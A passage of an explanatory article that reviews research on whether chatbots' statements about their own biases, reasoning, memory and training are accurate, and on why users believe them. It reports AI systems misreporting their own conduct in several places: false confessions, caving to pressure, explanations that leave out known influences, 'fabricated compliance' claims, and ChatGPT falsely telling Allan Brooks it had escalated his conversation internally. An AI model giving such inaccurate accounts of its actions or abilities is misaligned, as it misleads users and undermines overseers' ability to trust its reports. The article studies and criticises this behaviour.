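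The one hint of self-knowledge was on demographic bias, where the predictions models made from the exact questions contained a little information that other models' average behaviour did not (partial correlation 0.15, 95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). That information could also come from reading the questions carefully, which an outsider can do.

### A more flattering number

The one consistent difference when models were asked about themselves was that they predicted better results than they did for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 0.15 lower. For example, a model that expected an AI agent to do something harmful in 40 percent of cases would put its own rate at about 25 percent. With the exact questions, the difference was still 0.09. On the knowledge evaluation, where a high score is good,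 models predicted higher scores for themselves.

The figure of 0.15 excludes demographic bias, where the researchers found no such shift. They added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is less secure than their planned findings. But it fits a broader pattern, since the models generally understated their own harmful behaviour, and asking them about AI agents in general removed most of the error.

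A model could understate its bad behaviour because it lacks the information or because it was trained not to disclose it. To tell which, Blandfort and Pawar used a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. People see a list of behaviours and say only how many apply to them, and researchers infer the answer about a sensitive behaviour by comparing the counts for lists with and without it. The method didn't improve the answers of the six smaller models, which had a correlation of 0.00 with their behaviour. This makes it less likely that these models had accurate information and were trained to withhold it, though the researchers accept that they can't rule it out.

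Training models on records of their own behaviour helped only narrowly. The researchers fine-tuned four models on measurements of each model's own behaviour, and the models learned to predict those measurements. But fine-tuning also changed how they behaved. A model might learn that it gives in on 30 percent of law questions, while the same training reduces the rate to 15 percent and makes its report outdated. The improvement also did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

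This seems to conflict with the work of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models learned to report their preferences much better. The results may differ because the models had to report different things. A preference for distant hotels affects each choice of hotel, so the network may represent that preference whenever it chooses one. But the network can produce any single answer without calculating how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation, but they didn't test it by looking inside the models.

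The study leaves open the possibility that larger models will do better. The frontier models' reports could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 worse to 0.17 better than the smaller models'. Some frontier models never misbehaved in some evaluations, so there was no pattern to predict, and they may have recognised that they were being tested.

### Confessions on demand

Models sometimes accept a false accusation instead of denying it. In the blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane describes starting a new conversation, with no chat history, and asking ChatGPT to apologise for having urged her to hire a giraffe as chief executive. It had never given this advice, but it apologised and explained that it had paid too much attention to the candidate's charisma and height.

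ChatGPT also apologised for advising Shane to trade a cow for three beans, although it had never given that advice. Its reply gave the cause as a possible "subconscious bias toward narrative archetypes" in which bad deals turn out well.

These requests are obviously jokes, so ChatGPT may just have been playing along. Shane therefore also tried an ordinary complaint, that ChatGPT had told her to plant radishes too late. It had not, but it said it had given her timing better suited to tomatoes or beans and promised to do better with radishes in future. A gardener could easily have believed this explanation. These anecdotes can't show how often chatbots make false confessions, but they show that a chatbot can confess in plausible detail to a mistake it didn't make.

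Questions with known answers give better evidence of how easily models give way. UNESCO and University College London tested this in a November 2026 report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* According to *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026), the researchers challenged answers that 15 models had got right, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and made-up evidence. Every model gave way on some answers. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first disagreement. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) puts the overall drop in accuracy at 31 to 35 percentage points.

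Users can also push a model towards the right answer. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested OpenAI models on questions from simulated students. The accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to 14.7 when the student mentioned the right one. The effects were generally much smaller in the full-sized models. So when a model adopts a user's view, whether the model is right depends mostly on whether the user is.

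None of these studies asked models about their own biases. But training data contains plenty of text about what causes climate change, and usually nothing about whether a particular model rates conservatives lower. It would be surprising if a model resisted pressure more firmly on questions about its own bias than on questions about climate change. If a model agrees under pressure that it is biased against conservatives, the user should want to know whether it would also have agreed that it is biased against liberals.

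Models are also bad at predicting whether they will give in to users. In the evaluation of this behavior, Blandfort and Pawar found that the models nearly always denied that they would do it. A user could therefore receive a false assurance that a chatbot will stand by correct answers, then get it to abandon one a minute later.

### Reasons missing from explanations

Most users probably care more about why a model gave them a particular answer than about its general tendencies. Researchers can check the model's explanation of an answer by deliberately introducing something that influences the answer and seeing whether the explanation mentions it.

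In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for choosing A. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

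The same study tested social bias with ambiguous stories about two people, such as a Black man and a white man in a car park. The researchers then swapped what the two men were doing. In some cases a model picked the Black man as the suspicious one in both versions, and each time its explanation cited what he was doing. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a reader can see the bias only by comparing the two.

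In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). They added hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25 percent of these cases on average, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Written reasoning is therefore more revealing than the explanations in the 2023 study, but it still omitted a known cause most of the time.

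A model can omit an influence on its answer without trying to hide it. It may treat a request for reasons as a request to justify the answer, as one of Bortolotti's imaginary shoppers did, and a professor's opinion is a poor justification for an answer in physics. Either way, a user checking for bias doesn't learn about the influence.

These tests are becoming less useful because newer models are harder to sway with planted hints. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. A model that ignores a professor's supposed opinion might still respond to an applicant's name, so a good score on the hint test would be only weak evidence that the model is free of other biases.

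### Explanations that help and still mislead

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to related questions. If an explanation names the factors that affected the model's answer, the observer should predict better after reading it. This approach doesn't depend on tricking the model.

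For example, a model reads a description of a patient and predicts heart disease, giving the patient's age as a reason. An observer sees this answer and then has to guess what the model will say about a similar but younger patient. The observer, which is another language model, guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

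score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer gets 70 of 100 guesses right without explanations and 80 with them, the explanations remove 10 of its 30 errors, so the score is about 33 percent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with five models as observers. Every model's explanations reduced the observers' errors, by 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Explanations therefore contain some information about how a model decides, even though they can leave out hints.

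A model's explanation of its own answer helped only slightly more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9 percent of errors, and other models' explanations removed 31.7 percent. Across five families of models, the advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. At 30 errors per 100 guesses, even a 4.3-point advantage means only about one more correct guess.

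This small advantage is still evidence of privileged access. Part of it may come from written reasoning that the outsiders couldn't see, but Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first, also had a 1.7-point advantage. Blandfort and Pawar found hardly any advantage, but they asked for rates across many situations, while Mayne and colleagues asked about one answer and tested it on nearly identical cases. A model could have some access to what affected a single answer without knowing how often it does something.

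Another way to test an explanation is to have a model act on it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to make small edits to a text, such as a film review, that would change their own verdict on it. They then gave each model its edited text to see whether the verdict changed. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Success may not require much self-knowledge, since turning a review's praise into criticism would probably change almost any reader's verdict.

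Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the key reasons for a verdict before editing the text. The edits then matched the evidence that people had marked as important more closely, but were less likely to change the model's verdict. This is a reason to be careful with explanations that sound good, because the models became worse at identifying what their own verdict depended on even as they explained it more like a person would.

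An explanation can improve an observer's predictions and still hide a bias, because biases often affect only a small share of decisions. Suppose a bank's model bases loan decisions mostly on income and debt, but an applicant's race changes its answer in 3 cases out of 100. An explanation that names income and debt might help an observer predict 80 of those decisions correctly instead of 70. The 3 cases would be among the 20 the observer still gets wrong, and nothing in the explanation would point to them. The explanation would help an applicant decide whether to pay off a credit card, but it would not help a regulator looking for discrimination and might mislead them.

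Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that explanations conceal social bias, and mostly found none. They called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five observers to the wrong guess, which happened with 5.8 to 15.1 percent of explanations in the ten models they list. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation differed between the two cases, but not if sex, race or age did. This is more reassuring about large effects in those tasks than about small ones, because a trait that rarely changes an answer can't mislead observers often.

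One of their moral dilemmas provides an example of a misleading explanation. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

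The models answered each version only once, so this pair can't establish that GPT-5.2 consistently favours women. Repeating both versions many times could show whether it does. A more detailed explanation of the first answer probably wouldn't, because GPT-5.2 had already given a complete and sensible reason without mentioning gender.

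## What models say about memory and learning from conversations

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she doesn't eat mushrooms, and it replies, "I'll remember that for next time." She can check this by starting a new chat tomorrow and asking for a recipe, whereas checking for bias takes hundreds of paired answers. Whether the chatbot remembers depends mostly on the software around the model.

The promise is also ambiguous, because people use "learning" for four different things, and a chatbot can do one without the others.

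| What "learning" could mean | What the model can see | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Using earlier text in the same chat | The text, as long as it stays in the context window | The user, by comparing later answers with the transcript |
| Product memory | Notes or past chats that the application puts into the context window, and confirmation of a new note if the application provides it | The user, in the memory settings or in a new chat |
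| Later training on stored chats | Nothing, unless someone supplies the company's policy and the account's settings | The company; users can check only the policy and their settings |
| An immediate change to the model's weights | Nothing that would show such a change | The developer, or anyone who runs an open model and compares its weights before and after a chat |

### One promise, four meanings

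If "next time" means the next recipe in the same chat, the promise is usually true, because the message about mushrooms is still in the context window. The promise can fail in a very long chat, where the application may cut or summarise the oldest messages to make room. The model may then have no sign that anything is missing.

A model's promise to remember something in a later chat depends on the product's memory feature. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT saves a memory. The model sends a note to a separate tool, the tool confirms the update, and the application can use the note in later chats. After a successful save, the statement "I've saved that" can be based on the tool's confirmation, which is in the conversation record. But a model can also write the same words without having used the tool.

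Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved, taken from the data of 80 regular users. Only 84 of the notes, or 4 percent, followed an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". A user therefore can't assume that ChatGPT has saved nothing just because nobody mentioned saving.

Most of the notes were faithful to the conversation, and 84 percent followed directly from what the user had written. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT was not supposed to save sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. Yet about 7 percent of the notes contained information of the kinds that EU law protects most strictly, most often about health. That figure is rough, because a language model classified the notes and agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time. Still, a chatbot could quote the policy correctly and be wrong about what it had saved. Users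 can check by opening ChatGPT's list of memories, where they can also change or delete them.

The company might also train a later model on the chat, but this is very unlikely to make the chatbot's promise true, because nothing in training would link mushrooms to this user's account. If the new model did memorise details from the chat, it could repeat them to anybody, which is a privacy risk.

Finally, the user might think the conversation has changed the model itself, as it would change a friend's memory. In an ordinary chatbot it hasn't, because the weights stay fixed during the chat. The same model also serves many people, so a change made for one would affect the rest.

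The opposite answer, "I don't learn from our conversations", has the same problem. It is true in the sense that the model's weights don't change during the chat, but a user could easily take it to mean that the company will never train on what she wrote.

### How a true answer about training went out of date

A company's own policy is usually the best public evidence about later training. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not.

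Both people and chatbots with search tools can have trouble finding these rules. OpenAI relied on at least six separate policies, so a chatbot could retrieve one and miss the relevant rule. King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information. Even a complete policy would only specify which chats a company may use. Finding out whether it used a particular chat would require its internal records.

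Policies also change. Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary consumer chats only if users opted in. It then began using them unless users opted out. King and colleagues date the main policies they collected to May 2025, but their count of six seems to fit Anthropic only after this change.

A Claude model that finished training in spring 2025 could have learned from Anthropic's own pages that the company asked permission before training on a user's chats. If it told users this, the answer would have been accurate in July but false in December for a user who had left the new default in place. The model's weights would have been the same on both dates, and the answer would have sounded just as confident.

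The findings of King and colleagues can also go out of date. Their count describes policies from 2025, so it doesn't show what any of the six companies does in late 2026. To find that out, a user needs to check the company's current policy for their type of account, then the account's own setting.

### The same answer on different accounts

Memory and training are separate processes, and a company can give each its own setting. The table applies two statements to four accounts at an imaginary company that does this.

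| Account settings | "I'll remember that in a new chat" | "The company can train on this chat" |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on, training on | True, if the application saves a note | True |
| Memory on, training off | True, if the application saves a note | False |
| Memory off, training on | False | True |
| Memory off, training off | False | False |

Users can't reliably tell from a chatbot's behavior what their memory and training settings are. Someone with memory on and training off may see the chatbot bring up mushrooms a month after she mentioned them, and conclude that the company has trained on her chats. If memory is off and training is on, the chatbot seems to forget everything, although the company may be keeping the chats for training.

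Real products involve more cases than these. Anthropic's 2025 change applied to consumer accounts but not business accounts. A company may also make exceptions, such as for chats that users submit as feedback. A model that can't see the account could still accurately say, "That depends on your settings, which I can't see." If it gives everyone a plain yes or no, it will be wrong for some users.

### What users think happens to their chats

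Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users about how they thought memory worked, with ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. Participants described three theories, and some said they had no clear idea.

Some participants thought that memory lasted only for a single chat, so they might start a new one to clear away a misunderstanding. Others thought that memory was added to the model's training data. One of them suspected that the company relabelled old chats and put them into the model, and worried that it had been training on them from the start.

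Another group described a more active process. One participant suggested that the model picks out the points it needs to remember and puts them in a separate "memory". Some of the participants who admitted they had no clear idea had technical backgrounds. One of the 18, an AI researcher, had never used the memory function.

All three theories describe something real. The single-chat theory fits the context window, the training theory fits what a company may later do with stored chats, and the separate-store theory is close to the notes that Dash and colleagues examined. Participants often applied a reasonable idea to the wrong process. For example, someone who believes that memory is training might turn off memory and think this also stops the company from training on the chats.

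The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly university-educated, so the interviews show that these theories exist but not how common they are. In an older study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users. Most did not know they could stop OpenAI from training on their chats, and the researchers thought the design of the opt-out page discouraged people from opting out. Users who don't know the setting exists have no reason to ask whether a chatbot's general answer applies to their own accounts.

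### When users assume an ability the chatbot lacks

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined whether chatbots correct these mistakes when they come up. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The WildChat service could only read and write text. It couldn't open web pages, run code or keep anything from one conversation to the next, so the researchers knew that any claim to the contrary was false.

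The researchers used language models to search 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python for users who assumed an ability that the assistant lacked, then read 754 likely cases themselves. In 450 of these, a user seemed to have made this mistake. Nearly half, 221, involved opening web pages or using other online material, and only eight involved memory of earlier conversations. The numbers can't show how common each mistake is, because the automated search probably missed some cases. Some users may also have been testing the assistant with requests they expected to fail.

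The assistant handled the memory requests inconsistently. One user had forgotten a message from an earlier session and asked to see it again, and the assistant correctly replied that it kept no information between interactions. When another user said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, the assistant asked, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" even though it had no record of it.

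Five users made a different mistake by trying to clear the current conversation with a command, usually "clear". The assistant told none of them that no such command existed. One got the reply "Understood!" and moved on to a new topic, perhaps believing that the assistant had forgotten the old one.

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "fabricated compliance" for replies in which the assistant acts as if it has done something it can't do. When a user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, the assistant said it had set one for 2pm. It told another user that it had tested some code on a website. In a chess-like game, it said a random function had "returned the number 3", but when the user questioned this, it called its numbers "purely hypothetical examples".

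An assistant could also replace a correct answer with a false one when a user persisted. One user asked to see the contents of a log file, and the assistant correctly replied that it had no access to log files. The user kept asking, and the assistant eventually invented an example file and the output of a program for reading it.

In 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7 percent, the assistant explicitly said it couldn't do something. The researchers counted phrases such as "I cannot", so they will have missed subtler corrections. The rate was 62.9 percent when users wanted a picture or other non-text output, but 25.3 percent when they expected web access. Users can notice a missing picture more easily than an invented summary of a web page, which can look just like a real one.

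This may explain why some mistakes lasted longer than others. The researchers tracked users by internet address. Of those who expected web access, 18 percent did so in more than one conversation, but none of the 62 who wanted a picture or similar output asked again in another. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who saw the assistant fail may have stopped using it. A false promise to remember is probably more like an invented summary than a missing picture, because the user finds out only in a later chat, if at all.

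Many chatbots can now search the web, run code and save notes, so requests that would have failed in 2023 are often reasonable. This can make a false claim such as "I've set a reminder" harder to spot, because some similar-looking products can set reminders.

### Allan Brooks asks ChatGPT to report itself

In May 2025, ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, a series of falsehoods about its abilities. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), the conversation began on 6 May with a question about pi. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. The conversation grew to more than a million words.

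Brooks had doubts throughout and repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it replied, "No, I'm not role-playing". This self-report addressed the point he needed to check, and it led him to continue.

ChatGPT's memory feature may have played a part. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT in April so that it could use details from a person's earlier chats. The update changed what the model could read about Brooks, but his chats did not change its weights as he typed, although Milton writes that he was unwittingly "training" ChatGPT to tell him what he wanted to hear.

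On 24 May Brooks described his theory to Google's Gemini as a hypothetical case, and it estimated that his chance of being right was close to zero. Gemini had given him a much more flattering answer earlier, when he asked more leading questions. For half an hour he passed messages between Gemini and ChatGPT, until ChatGPT wrote that the discoveries were not real after all. He then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI.

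*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for ...". It also said it had submitted "multiple critical flags". When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT answered that phrases such as "report yourself" automatically triggered a critical flag and that OpenAI's safety teams would review the session manually, as Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. It also told him that "someone real" was already looking at his case.

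Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, later analysed the full transcript with Brooks's permission. He found that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation. He told Nolan that ChatGPT was so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability after he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

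Adler knew far more about ChatGPT than almost any user, but he still couldn't settle the question by reading what it had written. Brooks sensibly asked for proof, but ChatGPT could only respond with more text, and the evidence he needed was in OpenAI's records.

Part of ChatGPT's answer might have been true by luck. OpenAI had software that could detect some kinds of trouble in a conversation, and a message about distress might have set off an alert. ChatGPT couldn't see whether it had, so its report would have been ungrounded either way. Both news reports say that ChatGPT lied, but the transcript fits confabulation at least as well, since ChatGPT's answer is the sort of thing a company might write to someone with a serious complaint.

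Sycophancy is another likely factor. Adler analyzed one conversation of more than 200 messages using safety tools that OpenAI had helped develop. The tools rated 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. A model that agrees this readily may well agree to report itself whether or not it can.

Brooks also complained to OpenAI directly. Most of the replies were generic, and one explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A support worker eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks sued the company in November 2025. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. According to Futurism, one of Adler's main recommendations is that companies stop misleading users about what their chatbots can do.

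### False claims of ability in delusional chats

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) measured how often chatbots misrepresent their abilities in conversations like Brooks's. The study covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to check every message and mark those in which the chatbot misstated its abilities or limits, including promises it couldn't keep. For the average participant, the model marked 36.7 percent of the chatbot's messages.

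This figure is weak evidence about ordinary users because the researchers looked for people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. Many participants came from a support group. Some logs came through the Human Line Project, where Brooks now works, so the study may overlap with his case or others like it.

The figure is probably too high even for these 19 people. Moore and colleagues had human raters check 20 messages for this category. The language model had marked 14 of them, and a majority of the raters agreed on only five. If the same proportion held across all the logs, the corrected share would be:

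0.367 × 5/14 ≈ 0.13

That is about 13 percent of chatbot messages. A sample of 14 is far too small for a reliable correction, and the raters were unanimous on only 12 of the 20 messages. The category is also much broader than memory or reporting, since it includes, for example, claims to have touched the user and promises to keep information private.

Users in these logs were repeatedly confused about chatbot memory. One complained to a chatbot about what it could access: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't". Others invented rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next.

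One of these participants asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. This probably worked to some extent, because the message was in the context window each time. The participant was doing by hand roughly what an application does with saved notes to provide memory. The chatbot's explanation was that the participant had "built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

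## Why users believe what models say about themselves

There are good reasons to expect that many users accept what a chatbot says about itself, though it is unclear how many do. People are used to getting useful answers when they ask someone to explain a decision. They tend to trust long answers and answers that come with reasons, and they may take an admission of fault as a sign of honesty. They also rarely find out when a self-report is wrong. Some users do question these reports. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for proof that it had reported itself to OpenAI.

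Most of the relevant experiments tested a slightly different question, such as whether an explanation makes people more confident in a chatbot's answer to a quiz question. Applying their results to a model's claims about itself, such as "I have no political bias," requires an inference that some experiments support better than others.

### Asking people for their reasons usually works

The easiest way to find out why a colleague ranked one job applicant above another is to ask. The answer may leave out an influence the colleague didn't notice, but it will often be informative. People know their own plans and feelings, and they have also reported fairly accurately which features mattered when they chose homes. A chatbot that writes "I ranked her second because she has less experience" gives the kind of answer that people have learned to find useful.

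The philosopher Paul Grice described a related expectation in 1975. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) summarises it as a rule that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Listeners usually assume that speakers follow this rule. When a colleague says "I chose it because of the price", listeners learn about the price and also infer that the colleague was in a position to know. The second inference is doubtful when the speaker is a chatbot.

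People don't have to think a chatbot has a mind to believe what it says about itself. Researchers have long studied how people apply social rules to computers without meaning to, and Sen and Lee (2026) built on that work in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, an experiment with 120 people. Each participant chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot that asked about their day and hobbies and made remarks such as "Italian is my favorite cuisine". Participants rated Drew's likeability above 6 out of 7 on average. One wrote, "I forgot that Drew was AI", while another felt the same about Drew as about "my pencil eraser".

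Sen and Lee did not ask whether anyone believed that Drew had a favourite cuisine. They also did not test a version of Drew that avoided the first person, so the experiment can't show how much the "I" contributed to Drew's appeal.

In another experiment, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people whether chatbots have intentions, consciousness, emotions and similar qualities. The average answer was 2.39 on a scale from 1 to 7, and most of those who explained their answer said that chatbots lack human qualities. Yet the participants who thought chatbots were least able to understand feelings, think and tell right from wrong were more likely than others to prefer a sympathetic apology from one, which suggests that people can like a chatbot's sympathy without believing that it feels any.

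People can also mistake an argument for an account of how a model reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, some of them with explanations. One participant disliked the one-sentence answers because they "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion". The longer answers did not explain that either, because the researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend, right or wrong, and asked why it was correct. The complaint makes sense only if Theta's arguments were records of its reasoning. This is only one comment, but the same mistake would lead a user to believe that a chatbot's stated reasons for ranking an applicant second were what caused the ranking.

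### Longer explanations inspire more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 quiz questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it had assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw these probabilities.

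Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers, so that about 80 percent of the answers held with 80 percent confidence are right. To measure how far off it is, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)

Suppose a participant is 90 percent confident in 30 of the 40 answers and 50 percent confident in the other 10. If 18 of the 30 are right, the gap in that group is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If 5 of the 10 are right, the gap in the other group is zero. The calibration error is then 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.225, or 22.5 percentage points.

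Steyvers and colleagues define the "calibration gap" as the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. People's error was much larger with all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident in the model.

People were also bad at telling which of the models' answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 59 to 60 percent for people's confidence and 50 percent for guessing. The models had useful information about which of their answers to trust, but their explanations mostly failed to convey it.

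In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations of three lengths. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 percent with the longest explanations and 57 percent with the shortest.

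People were also much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which this wording matched the model's confidence. For self-reports, such warnings help only if they depend on how reliable the answer is, but a model can learn to repeat a phrase such as "I may have biases" whatever the facts are.

The overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone used to a chatbot doing well on easier questions would expect higher accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length. All the explanations were fluent, so the experiment didn't measure how much fluency adds to the overconfidence.

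Participants were estimating whether quiz answers were right, and most were not experts in the subjects. Users asking a chatbot about its training are usually in a similar position, so length could well affect them in the same way. ChatGPT's apology for bad radish advice it had never given probably sounded more believable because it gave details about tomatoes and beans.

### Unsound reasons can still persuade

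*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasons can make a false claim more convincing. The 589 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI verdict on each statement and could change their rating. Some saw only "This is false", while others also saw an explanation GPT-3 had written.

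Wrong verdicts on headlines misled people more when an explanation was added. Belief in false headlines rose by a further 0.32 points, and belief in true ones fell by a further 0.72. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly better protected.

Explanations for wrong verdicts also changed people's ratings more than explanations for right ones did. This may be because an honest explanation often supports what people already think, leaving less room for them to change their minds. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, so it is less secure than the main finding.

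Logically invalid explanations were less convincing. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "I was trained on text from many countries, so I am not biased" is invalid because a model trained on such text can still be biased, and a careful user could notice this without knowing anything about the model. "I can't reproduce any text that I wasn't trained on, and I wasn't trained on your novel, so I can't reproduce it" is valid, but its second premise is false if the novel was in the training data, which the user usually can't check. Skill in logic therefore does little to protect users from a valid explanation with a false premise.

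Explanations can also influence people on subjects they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used questions about everyday life, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People read arguments by GPT-4o for an answer, against it, or both, and then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with ratings that other people had given in an earlier study without reading any arguments.

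The table gives average ratings for answers accompanied by an argument in their favour. Its two rows cover questions about social situations and questions about general common sense.

| Questions | Correct answer, before → after | Wrong answer, before → after | Gap between them, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 4.10 → 3.84 | 2.34 → 2.81 | 1.76 → 1.03 |
| General common sense | 4.35 → 3.91 | 2.41 → 2.86 | 1.94 → 1.05 |

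Supporting arguments don't always make an answer more believable. In an experiment by Palta and colleagues, they made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers less so, which shrank the gap between the two by more than 40 percent. The researchers suggest that people who read an argument that something obvious is "plausible" may start to doubt that it is obvious.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether explanations change what people do. Its 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a class, or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw its explanation. The explanations came in neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive versions.

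People followed GPT-4o's predictions significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their own predictions were no more accurate. Persuasive explanations led to a smaller increase that was not clearly significant, perhaps because the most extreme ones put people off. In a further analysis, explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least about as much as how often they followed right ones, which may be why accuracy didn't improve.

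Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with factual questions. When Theta gave no sources, an explanation raised agreement with its correct answers from 67 to 78 percent, and with its wrong answers from 78 to 83 percent. The researchers had chosen hard questions, on which the wrong answer often seemed more likely. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Participants were likely to ask one after 71 percent of correct answers without an explanation or sources, but after only 28 percent of those with an explanation. If self-reports have the same effect, a plausible but false reason could stop a user from asking a question that would reveal the error.

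Marusich and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to explain "why you have this prediction", so its explanations were self-reports. But participants only had to decide whether to follow the prediction. They could follow it because the student's study habits seemed like a good reason to expect a pass, without having any view on whether those habits had influenced GPT-4o. The experiments by Danry, Palta and Kim and their colleagues are even less relevant to whether users believe self-reports, since they measured people's beliefs about headlines, everyday situations and facts.

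### Apologies and corrections

An admission of fault can seem more trustworthy than other statements because people don't usually blame themselves without a reason. Ashktorab and colleagues tested how people react to chatbot apologies, two of which mentioned the chatbot's training data.

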